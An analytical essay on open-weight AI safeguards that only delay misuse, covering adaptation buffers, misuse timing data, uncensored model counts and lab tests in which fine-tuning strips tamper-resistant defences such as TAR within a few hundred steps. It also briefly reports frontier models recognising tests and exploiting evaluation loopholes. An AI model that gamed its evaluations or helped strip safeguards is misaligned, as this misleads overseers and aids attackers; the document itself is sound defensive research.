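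Even a small risk of such a mistake could cancel the benefit. In the earlier example of calendar-tied harm, a three-month safeguard prevents $30 million of harm if the developer would have released the model anyway. If the developer releases it only because the safeguard looks strong, the safeguard leads to the other $330 million of harm. On average, the safeguard does more harm than good once the chance that it causes the release exceeds one in twelve, which is also the share of harm it prevents. This calculation leaves out the benefits of the extra release, which might be large.

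A developer can avoid the problem by deciding whether to release a model as if the safeguard did not exist. Özcan and colleagues recount that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before releasing it, and went ahead after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst its Inkling model could do. A safeguard added after such a decision can't have caused the release. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence that leading open-weight developers test their models rigorously.

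Developers could also describe their safeguards more modestly. Qi and colleagues cite the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can see from the rating that the protection is limited. Equally specific claims about AI safeguards would give less false assurance, although they would have to allow for tools that don't exist yet.

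### Opposite policies from the same premises

When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in involving OpenAI's models in July 2026, closed models refused to analyse the attack data, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, calls this overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. His example is a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week, when a hospital can't adapt that fast.

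Neither position depends on a safeguard lasting. SaferAI had found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set, so there were no refusals for anyone to remove. Delangue and Papadatos disagree about how quickly defences spread. Delangue is right that one good defence can protect many organisations, much as one uncensored model can serve many attackers. But an attacker can use the model as soon as it is running, while each hospital has to install the defence on systems that it can't easily switch off. Papadatos's point therefore also counts against short delays, since a few extra weeks may not be enough for a hospital to do anything.

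Others accept that safeguards on open weights can fail but still oppose a ban. The programmer known as antirez considers open models the mildest of the serious AI risks. He worries more about someone leaking a powerful closed model, and wants defenders to have wide access to AI that finds security flaws. *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that open weights will prove unsustainable, but argues for waiting until a first serious incident before spending political effort on restrictions. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

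Some would delay the release itself, while the developer can still change its mind. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* proposes that, if open models catch up with closed ones, defenders should get access for a period before the weights become public. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model and the company strengthened its controls. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model afterwards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such a pause lengthens the release lag without extending the safeguard life.

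A safeguard merely postpones harm only if most of the people it blocks still want to do harm when the safeguard breaks, and can find and run an unprotected model. The period in which they can do harm must also end later by about as much as it starts later, and defences must have barely improved by the time the safeguard breaks. Under these conditions, even a safeguard that lasted five years would only postpone the harm, though it is hard to believe that defences would improve so little in that time. The argument from false assurance depends on a different premise, that developers release dangerous models because they trust the safeguards. The undisputed fact that released weights cannot be recalled does not by itself establish any of these premises.

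## The case that delay is worth having without an early peak in harm

A delay can be worth having even if criminals would use a model as eagerly in its third year as in its first week. It might give society time to prepare, reduce misuse during the months before equally capable models appear, or deter people who won't go to much trouble. These arguments depend on different facts, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

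### Time to prepare

The preparation argument began as a reply to a more ambitious plan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed treating dangerous AI much as governments treat nuclear material. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard model weights against theft, and developers would build in safeguards and check who their customers are. They also suggested an international agreement not to release the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist's abilities. They didn't expect any single measure to be foolproof, and relied on several together to keep such models away from terrorists.

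Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replied the same year in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but objects that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls steeply once somebody has reached it. Training a frontier model, the most capable of its day, costs more each year, so few organisations can do it and a government could keep an eye on them. But Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for his attack, and such models keep getting cheaper.

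She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Many supporters of open weights conclude from this that nobody should try to control the spread of AI, but Toner points out that the danger would remain. She proposes treating the time between when an ability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available as an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Operators of critical infrastructure could rework their security, and software companies could build the newest AI into defensive products before attackers get anything similar. Governments could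 tighten the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as examples of the scale of effort she has in mind.

This argument holds even if misuse doesn't peak early. If hospitals are harder to attack on the day attackers get a new ability, every later attack does less damage.

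Most of Toner's buffer is the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. A safeguard on the open-weight model doesn't change that lag, but it adds time afterward. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, two leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 93 and 177 days. A safeguard that held for three months would roughly double the shorter buffer and lengthen the other by half, provided that no equally capable open-weight model without such a safeguard was released before the three months were up.

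Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay wide availability, as a temporary safeguard does, and the other is to recognise a dangerous ability sooner. A warning that comes three months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as a safeguard that lasts three months longer, and fine-tuning can't remove the warning.

Delay helps only if someone uses the time to strengthen defences. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access to AI, argues that leading companies have strong reasons to adopt AI defences but market incentives alone won't make them do so in time. It lists legal uncertainty and distrust of AI tools among the obstacles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society more resilient as "uneven and largely untested".

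Delaying misuse by a few months is most useful where defences spread gradually, as when a government helps hospitals secure their systems one at a time. It is of little use if the defence is a vaccine that is still years away.

Toner herself doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil. Even with a single threat, defenders might have too little time, because infrastructure could prove very hard to secure. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have hardly any buffer, and a safeguard on the next model would come too late. Fast progress has a mixed effect on the case for safeguards. If open-weight models follow closed ones more quickly, the delay from a safeguard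 makes up a larger part of the buffer, but the whole buffer covers less of the work defenders have to do.

### When a barrier counts

Engineers who protect nuclear plants have long counted delay as useful only if it comes after detection. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) explain in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, that a security system has to detect an intruder, delay him and respond before he finishes what he came to do. Delay before detection is "of no value" to the system, they write, because it gives the guards no extra time. The National Nuclear Security Administration's 2025 training slides, *PPS Design*, still list "delay after detection" as a principle.

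Suppose an intruder needs two minutes to cut through a fence, ten to break down a door and one to do his damage, while guards need six minutes to arrive. If an alarm on the fence goes off as he starts cutting, the guards catch him at the door. If the only alarm is behind the door, they arrive five minutes after he has finished. Even a door that took an hour to break down wouldn't help, because the guards would still set out only after he was through it.

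A safe that resists a burglar for 15 minutes is therefore useful mainly where somebody will come within 15 minutes. LPS 1175, a standard for doors and other barriers, also rates products by how long they hold against particular tools. *Buying time with robust physical security*, in International Security Journal, explains that the testers assume intruders know the product fully and will work harder when the prize is large and the risk of failure small. Like a burglar who has taken the safe home, a person who has downloaded a model can study all of its weights and fail a hundred times without anyone noticing. By the engineers' rule, a safeguard that only delays this person is worthless unless a warning comes from somewhere else, whether the delay is 15 minutes or 15 weeks.

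### Evaluations as the alarm

That warning could come from tests of closed frontier models. If a test shows that a new closed model can help a novice make a pathogen, defenders can expect open-weight models to do the same before long. Toner thought in 2025 that this warning had already come for known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

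This kind of warning comes before attackers have the open-weight model, so the safeguard's entire life comes after detection. Evaluations therefore satisfy the engineers' rule as far as timing goes. They can't when an open-weight model is the first model to have a dangerous ability, because defenders then start preparing on release day at the earliest and the safeguard has to provide the entire buffer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive pre-release testing for open-weight models that are more capable than closed ones.

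The alarm also has to be reliable. Whitehead and colleagues don't count a triggered sensor as detection until a person has judged the alarm to be genuine, and AI evaluations are hard to judge. The laboratory trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help suggests that OpenAI's warning came early. An early warning does little harm, since it gives defenders longer to prepare, although governments may stop paying for defences if several warnings in a row seem to come to nothing. Missing a dangerous ability is worse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes a reassuring result less trustworthy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that without systematic tracking, people may discover that a model was dangerous only after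 its release and misuse.

The result must then reach people who can act on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that people with trusted access to frontier systems and the skill to assess them must conduct security-relevant evaluations before deployment. Companies make this harder by keeping some of their strongest models to themselves. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the model has been public for at least 90 days. He is mainly concerned with making AI systems behave as intended, but the rule would also let outsiders learn sooner what the newest models can do.

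The response is a bigger problem than the alarm. Guards at a nuclear plant go to where the alarm sounded and stop the intruder. An evaluation of an AI model identifies an ability, so there is nobody to stop. The warning is more like a storm forecast, after which every town on the coast has to prepare separately. A plant's engineers can also measure how long its guards take to respond. Thompson and Youchison (2024), in *Advanced Delay Technologies*, advise designers to use simulations to choose barriers that give the rest of the security system the time it needs. It is much harder to estimate how long thousands of hospitals would need after a warning about AI, so a developer can't easily say whether three months of protection is plenty or far too little.

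Even with evaluations, therefore, the comparison with physical security holds only in part. Evaluations mean that the months a safeguard adds can count as delay after detection, but those months are worth little unless a slow response, spread over many organisations, is already under way.

Defenders may get another signal when somebody posts an uncensored model on a public site, because anyone watching the site can see that the safeguard has failed. By then the delay is over, but companies could at least strengthen their defenses against new attacks. An attacker who removes the safeguard and tells nobody gives no such signal.

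### Until an equal model arrives

The replacement argument starts from marginal risk, which is the risk open models add to what already exists. An open model might give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, for instance, but so might an internet search. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a framework for estimating marginal risk because people who disagreed about open models were often measuring different things. An analyst using it first specifies the threat, then establishes how serious it already is without open models and what defences exist. The analyst then estimates how much risk open models add and how easily new defences could deal with it, stating the assumptions made along the way. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete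 in six.

They judged that open models added little risk in one of their two examples, the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI as well. They judged the added risk to be considerable in the other, fake sexual images, because people could adapt open models to depict a particular person and defences were weak. The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024, and models have since become far better at hacking. By May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had confirmed that the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was real and consequential, according to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch May 2026* (2026).

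On this reasoning, a model adds danger only from its release until an equally capable model without safeguards becomes available. A safeguard that lasts through this period prevents all the harm the model could have added, even if misuse in general never peaks.

In the earlier example, misuse does $10 million of harm a month for 36 months. Suppose that an unprotected rival appears after four months. The model itself then adds only $40 million of harm, because attackers could have done the rest with the rival. A three-month safeguard prevents $30 million of this, or three quarters, which makes it look as effective as copy protection. But the same $30 million is only 8% of the victims' total losses, which fall from $360 million to $330 million. The two shares differ so much because the harm attributable to this model is concentrated in the first four months, while total harm continues at the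 same rate after the rival appears.

A safeguard that lasted a year would save only $10 million more, because the effective delay ends when the unprotected rival arrives. The extra months are worth much only if the rival is protected too. Whitehead and colleagues call the same idea balanced protection. A costly vault door that takes minutes to blow open is of little use if an intruder can get through the wall with hand tools in seconds.

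Developers do release unprotected substitutes for safeguarded models. Özcan and colleagues give an example from spring 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 from the same spring scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues caution that these benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so R1 may not have been an adequate substitute for someone building a weapon.

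A closed rival affects the calculation less than an open-weight one. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to a small group of companies, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release. O'Reilly relayed a description of GPT-5.5 as "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". But OpenAI can block users, so attackers don't get the freedom that an uncensored open-weight model would give them. The size of this difference depends on how well OpenAI's controls work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

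When an ability is already widespread, a new model that has it creates no new period of danger. Kapoor and colleagues note that people will go on making fake sexual images with old image models even if future ones have robust safeguards.

If every developer of leading open-weight models used safeguards that lasted three months, most attackers would get each new ability three months later. Defenders would gain those three months with every generation of models, which is worth much more than a single delay. But one unprotected release at the same level would cancel the gain for that generation, and some leading developers do release such models. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of the hacking tasks that SaferAI set it.

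### People who will not take the trouble

A safeguard can keep deterring opportunistic attackers even after sophisticated ones have defeated it. Opportunistic attackers misuse only what is easy to get, while sophisticated attackers have the skill or money to remove safeguards or find substitutes. Somebody who impulsively asks an ordinary model to help him harass a former partner may give up when it refuses, even though he could find an uncensored version with a few searches.

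Fake sexual images suggest that even a small inconvenience can deter misuse. People could make them with Photoshop for years, but it took time and skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite a bot on the messaging app Telegram, which people used to generate more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Presumably few of its users would have made the images by hand.

The same case shows that deterrence weakens once somebody has packaged a model for the purpose, because people with no expertise can then use it. Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally too late to stop the spread of the underlying image models, many of which run on a phone or laptop. But they think cracking down on the distribution of models tailored to making such images is feasible and justified. If hosting sites removed uncensored language models in the same way, those models would be harder to find, and some deterrence would remain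 after the safeguards were broken.

Layered safeguards can also deter attackers. Thompson and Youchison point out that barriers requiring different tools increase both the skill and the time an intruder needs. If a model both refuses to help with viruses and lacks knowledge of virology, an attacker who wants that help has two such barriers to overcome. He might give up at either one, unless a version of the model with both safeguards undone is already online.

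Physical security engineers mostly leave deterrence out of their calculations. Whitehead and colleagues accept that a well-protected site may discourage some intruders, though not a determined one, and that a barrier can help do so even before anyone detects the intruder. But they consider the effect nearly impossible to measure. Purvis (2013) reports in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* that Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a well-regarded book on designing security systems, also sees little value in deterrence for securing an asset.

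Their scepticism makes sense for a nuclear reactor, where a single determined group could cause a disaster, and it applies almost as well to bioweapons. It applies much less to harassment, petty fraud or fake sexual images, where the total harm is the sum of many small offences. A safeguard that stopped half of the casual offenders would prevent a lot of harm even if every determined offender got through.

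Deterrence is as difficult to measure for AI as for nuclear plants. Whitehead and colleagues call it a mistake to credit a security system with deterring attacks just because nobody has attacked. Few known cases of misuse of a protected model might mean that its refusals put people off, that people used another model instead, or that hardly anyone wanted to misuse it. The developer of a closed model could check its records to see whether users tried again after a refusal, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such records.

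## When misuse happens in the life of a released model

A safeguard that holds for three months can prevent most of a model's misuse only if most of it would have happened in those three months. Volckmann could use reviews and player counts to see when games sell. Nobody has equivalent data on when open-weight models are misused, but researchers can count a model's downloads and the modified versions people publish, and police can report which models turn up in their investigations. The measures that best show timing mostly reflect ordinary users.

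### Ordinary use

Fine-tuned versions are one sign of interest in a model. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to describe how they accumulate with a formula that other researchers had devised for citations of scientific papers. A paper often collects citations quickly at first and then more slowly. In the version for AI models, the number of fine-tuned versions *t* months after release is:

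**c(t) = e^(λ·Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter μ sets how soon interest builds, σ sets how long it lasts, and λ sets how large the total eventually becomes.

Bhandari and colleagues found that the curve fits most models reasonably well, but a good fit alone isn't evidence of an early peak. The formula levels off whatever the data look like, because Φ can't exceed 1 and the total therefore can't exceed e^λ − 1. A good fit can only show when the levelling off happens, and for some well-known models that is implausibly late. The fitted λ for Llama 2 7B is 17.2, which implies an eventual total of about 30 million fine-tuned versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of models of every kind on Hugging Face at about two million. The formula also failed to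 fit ten of the fifty models with the most fine-tuned versions, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which later became the most downloaded model in its size class.

The curve did worse with downloads. Bhandari and colleagues had daily counts only from September 2024, after most of their models had come out, and the fit was poor outside the DeepSeek family. They forecast from DeepSeek-R1's first 20 days that it would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of release. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count 24.8 million by 23 May 2026, more than a year after the model came out. The two teams count somewhat differently, but that can hardly explain a fiftyfold difference.

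Lambert and Brand also give each model's total downloads at fixed times from 7 to 180 days after release. Subtracting each total from the next shows whether interest fades.

| Model | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 | Days 91–180, per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7 million | 3.8 million | 3.8 million | 3.7 million |
| DeepSeek OCR | 4.3 million | 5.1 million | 3.4 million | 2.9 million |
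| Kimi K2.5 | 1.4 million | 4.2 million | 4.8 million | not yet known |
| GLM-5 | 4.4 million | 2.2 million | 1.5 million | not yet known |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 246,000 | 77,000 | 49,000 | not given |

If a game's sales halve every three weeks, its second month brings in 37% as much as its first, and its third month 14%. Downloads of MiniMax M2.1 come close to this pattern, at 31% and 20%. GLM-5's downloads fell more slowly, and the rate of Kimi K2.5 downloads was still rising after three months. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 2.7 million downloads after 30 days and 21.5 million after 180. The first 90 days account for 48% of that total, close to the 50% that a constant rate would give. Lambert and Brand picked these models because their launches were notable, so the table can't show which pattern is typical, but it does show that an early peak is far from universal.

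### Why downloads mislead

A person can use a model for years after downloading it once, and a company can serve thousands of customers from a single download, so download counts can understate use. Automated software inflates the counts by downloading the same model over and over. Longpre and colleagues mention a popular program for running language models whose developers' automatic tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. They found that such software makes models from before 2023 look much more popular than they are.

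To correct for this, they count at most one download per user per day, and for many comparisons they ignore models more than a year old. Ignoring older models makes sense for ranking developers, but it also hides any real demand for them. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, got past the age filter, apparently because somebody had uploaded it again, and it accounts for 2.4% of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

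Usage records show much faster turnover. OpenRouter is a service through which customers send requests to many models. Meta's share of the open-model text it handled fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, according to Lambert and Brand, partly because they counted only each month's ten most used models. Meta's Llama models were still downloaded about another 150 million times between September 2025 and March 2026, after they had dropped off that list.

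OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and many evidently do so within months. If criminals did the same, misuse of each model would peak early. But criminals probably aren't among these customers, since *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one uncensored model among the 529 that OpenRouter offered.

### Abusive imagery

The most direct evidence on when misuse happens concerns child sexual abuse imagery. In a partly redacted note of 30 March 2026, Europol (2026) listed the image models most popular with people who make it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still one of them, at least 39 months after its release. FLUX, which was released in August 2024, had become popular very quickly. Offenders as a group therefore adopt new models early and keep using old ones for years.

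Misuse of FLUX began soon after its release, so even a short-lived safeguard could have prevented some of it. But offenders kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 for years, so a brief delay might have prevented only a small share of its misuse. If they had used it at a constant rate for those 39 months, the first three months would account for about 8% of the total use. The share would be smaller if use grew over time and larger if it peaked early. Europol gives no monthly figures, and "still used by many" could describe a model in steady use or one well past its peak.

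Yearly totals show the harm growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, as the technology for making them improved. The charity also finds that offenders still prefer open-source models, and that copies which run offline are very hard to remove.

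These totals are dated by when analysts assessed the material, so they can't show how misuse of any one model changed over time. They suggest that the harm rises when models gain a new ability, such as making convincing video. A safeguard on the first open-weight model with that ability would matter more than one on a model that only makes slightly better still images. But if offenders keep using the video models for as long as they have used Stable Diffusion 1.5, most of the misuse will still come after the first few months.

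### Uncensored language models

For language models, researchers have mostly counted how many uncensored versions are available. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face. The number of new ones each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. About three quarters of the total are compressed copies of other uncensored models, which people make so that the models will run on ordinary computers. The monthly figure also combines versions made from many different base models, so it could keep rising even if interest in each base model faded within weeks.

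Lin and colleagues also found old models in criminal use. GPT-J, which had been on Hugging Face since at least March 2022, reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot advertised for sale on a hacking forum in 2023. The team traced 52 web services to uncensored models. Many of these services offered erotic role-play, and some offered help with hacking. The most common model, used by 18 services, dated from 2023, although the researchers were still updating their data in July 2025.

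Old models stay in circulation partly because other people hold copies on separate accounts and sites, so taking down the original is unlikely to end its misuse. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies between January 2024 and early March 2026. That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, though one producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies. The second-largest redistributor, with 936 copies, vanished from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that copies of those files persist elsewhere.

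10a Labs also counted new applications built on uncensored models. People published about 30 a month on the code-sharing site GitHub in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. An automated classifier, which 10a Labs did not check against human judgement, labelled a quarter of the applications as openly malicious. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before a surge in the production of uncensored models. 10a Labs links the rise to the growth of Ollama, a program that installs a model with a single command. If malicious use follows the same pattern, it may pick up long after a model's release, once the model becomes easy to install. A safeguard that failed before then would have worked only while misuse was at its lowest.

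### From release to the first uncensored version

The safeguard life is the interval most needed to judge delay-only protection. Neither Lin and colleagues nor 10a Labs reports it, although both collected upload dates and, for most models, the name of the base model.

In Sokhansanj's collection of 8,608 uncensored repositories (a repository is a model's page and files), the number of new ones each month seemed to jump after major releases, including Llama 2 in the summer of 2023 and a Mistral model that autumn. This suggests that uncensored versions follow a release within weeks or a few months, but Sokhansanj inferred the link from a chart without measuring any intervals. For Qwen 3, the first uncensored version must have appeared well within five months, because Alibaba released the model in April 2025 and Sokhansanj had found 429 uncensored repositories based on it by 9 September.

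A proper calculation of the interval would have to account for models that never had a safeguard and for unreliable early dates. Lin and colleagues count the original Mistral 7B as uncensored because Mistral released it without a safeguard, so its interval is zero even though nobody removed one. Early dates are unreliable because Hugging Face has no creation dates before 2 March 2022. The first 36 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found all carry that date, and Bhandari and colleagues noticed it on much older models such as GPT-2.

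A version labelled "uncensored" may also not work well. When Lin and colleagues tested a sample, the uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for censored ones. Even a model that works may be too large for most people to run until somebody compresses it. In 10a Labs' view, a model that nobody has compressed and copied isn't really available to application developers at scale. The safeguard life can therefore differ between a well-equipped attacker, who can use the first upload, and an opportunistic one, who may have to wait for the compressed copy.

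The interval has probably become shorter. In late 2025, a new tool made it possible to remove refusals with a single command. The number of original uncensored models produced rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and one producer made uncensored versions of models from 72 base families in 79 days. Intervals from 2023 therefore probably overstate the time a developer can expect today, at least for ordinary refusals. A safeguard designed to resist fine-tuning might last longer.

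### How the timing differs between harms

Abusive imagery is the only main harm with reports of both quick adoption and use that lasts for years. None of these studies shows how misuse for fraud changes as a model ages. A scam message has to be fluent and believable, and a model that can write one doesn't get worse with age. Fraudsters can also keep finding new victims. These are reasons to expect a long plateau in misuse, in which case a few months of protection on the newest model would prevent little. But an ability that older models lack, such as holding a convincing phone conversation, could produce a burst of new fraud.

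The timing of cyberattacks probably depends on the kind of attack. Old models seem to be good enough for routine malicious code. WormGPT is one example, and 10a Labs describes two hacking tools that run on a version of Mixtral, a model that was already popular at the end of 2023. But a model that is better than its predecessors at finding unknown software flaws is most valuable to attackers when it first appears, before vendors have patched the flaws it can find. This is the kind of misuse that seems most likely to peak early, as game sales do. That is an inference from how patching works, because these studies don't report how old the model was at the time of each attack.

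Nobody has documented a biological attack carried out with help from an open-weight model, so there is no data on how long after a model's release such attacks happen. A single attack would give only one date, possibly a year or more after the attacker started using the model, and it would take a series of attacks to show a pattern.

The timing of other harms is a poor guide to when a biological attack might happen. Thousands of people make abusive images or send scam messages, many of them repeatedly, so their combined activity forms a curve over time. Very few people would attempt a biological attack, and their timing probably depends more on their own plans than on a model's release date. The constant monthly risk used in the earlier arithmetic is a reasonable starting point, but only an assumption.

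### Why people keep using old models

Offenders told each other on forums that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is excellent for beginners and for people with weaker computers, according to Europol. Some may use it because they like it. Others might prefer a newer model but be unable to run one or to find one without safeguards.

A safeguard on a new model won't affect people who are content with an old one, because they weren't going to switch. But if people stay with the old model because the new one refuses to help them, the safeguard is keeping them on a weaker tool, and continued use of old models is partly a sign that the safeguard is working.

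Hardware is clearly part of the explanation. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, while the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users switched to enormous models, while the typical user's models barely grew. But hardware can't explain everything. The most common uncensored model on the web services that Lin and colleagues studied was from 2023, even though these services run models on their own servers and don't depend on the customer's computer. The operators may have kept the older model to save money, since older models are often small and cheap to run, or because their customers liked it.

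Convenience also affects which models people use. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because Ollama's catalogue includes it by default. Developers who take whatever the catalogue offers may well change models when the catalogue changes. FLUX's rapid rise suggests that some offenders will also switch as soon as they can get a better model.

The web services could provide a fairly clean test. About four in five of those that Lin and colleagues traced offered more than one model. The services' records would show which model customers choose when an old and a new one are both available without safeguards, at the same price and with no demands on the customers' own computers. If most still chose the old one, preference would be the better explanation. For abusive imagery, police could date the files they seize and, where a file identifies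 the model that made it, plot each model's misuse over time.

Testing the effect of safeguards would require a study like Volckmann's comparison of games. A researcher could pair base models of similar size and quality, one that had a working uncensored version within days and another that had one only after months, then track how soon each appeared in criminal services. If users of older models switched to the second model only when its uncensored version came out, the safeguard had delayed them. If they still didn't switch, the safeguard had made little difference to them. Hugging Face already has the upload dates, but dated records of criminal use are much harder to get.

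## How long safeguards last once someone holds the weights

Nobody has published data on how long after a model's release the first working uncensored version appears, so the best evidence on how long safeguards last comes from lab tests. Researchers fine-tune a protected model as an attacker would and record how much training restores the blocked ability. Most safeguards fail within a few hundred training steps. The longest any has lasted in published tests is 10,000 steps, or about a working day on one rented chip.

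### Counting the steps

To measure how long a safeguard lasts, a tester fine-tunes the protected model on harmful material, questions it at intervals and notes when the blocked ability has returned. Testers can report the result as the number of training steps, the amount of text used or the computing time. In each step, the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve its answers on a small batch of examples.

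Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal version. Let θₜ be the weights after *t* steps of an attack, and let the loss L measure how badly the model reproduces the answers the attacker wants. The recovery time is the first step at which the expected loss falls to a chosen threshold ε:

**τ = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε }**

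The E stands for an average over the attack's random choices, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls that far, the recovery time is infinite. An attacker will use whichever attack works fastest, so a safeguard's real resistance is the shortest recovery time across all available attacks. Testers can try only some of these, and a model that survives 1,000 steps of one attack may fail after 50 steps of another.

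The attacker also needs a model that still works. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing tamper resistance, therefore excludes attacks that lower a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without this limit, one attack made the model Qwen3-8B more likely to answer harmful questions but cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues looked at four well-known defences and found that the developers of each had used a different set of tests.

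### Training a model to resist

In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reported that its method, TAR, could withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. TAR simulates attacks while the developer trains the model. Each round fine-tunes the model on harmful material, measures how much of the blocked ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training also penalises any loss of ordinary abilities.

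TAR's developers assumed an attacker with a limited budget, for example 500 training steps. They found that a training objective from earlier work protected the model for only the first few steps of a simulated attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. A different objective eventually protected it for the whole simulated attack, but this didn't guarantee protection against attacks that TAR had not simulated. Within months, Qi and colleagues showed that a change as small as a new random seed could defeat TAR.

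Hossain and colleagues later retested the model that TAR's developers had released. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for a harmful request, and TAR lowered the worst score after an attack by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, against about 45% for the same model without TAR. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much accuracy.

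The other defences did no better. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models, five of which had added defences, and searched for the settings that worked best against each model. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 while keeping most of its general ability. Defences did help against a weakened attack, limited to 64 steps and very little harmful material. In one case, careful tuning of a defence called Booster lowered the score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82.

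In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four models and continued the same attack for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.37 on average on the same kind of scale. With the most aggressive training setting, all six protected versions of Llama 3.1 finished with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the unprotected version's. In most runs, harmfulness rose over the same stretch of training as it did without a defence, so the defences often caused little delay.

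Zloczower and colleagues blame the way developers build these defences. Developers design each one to stop a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains only briefly. They must settle on the defence before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train.

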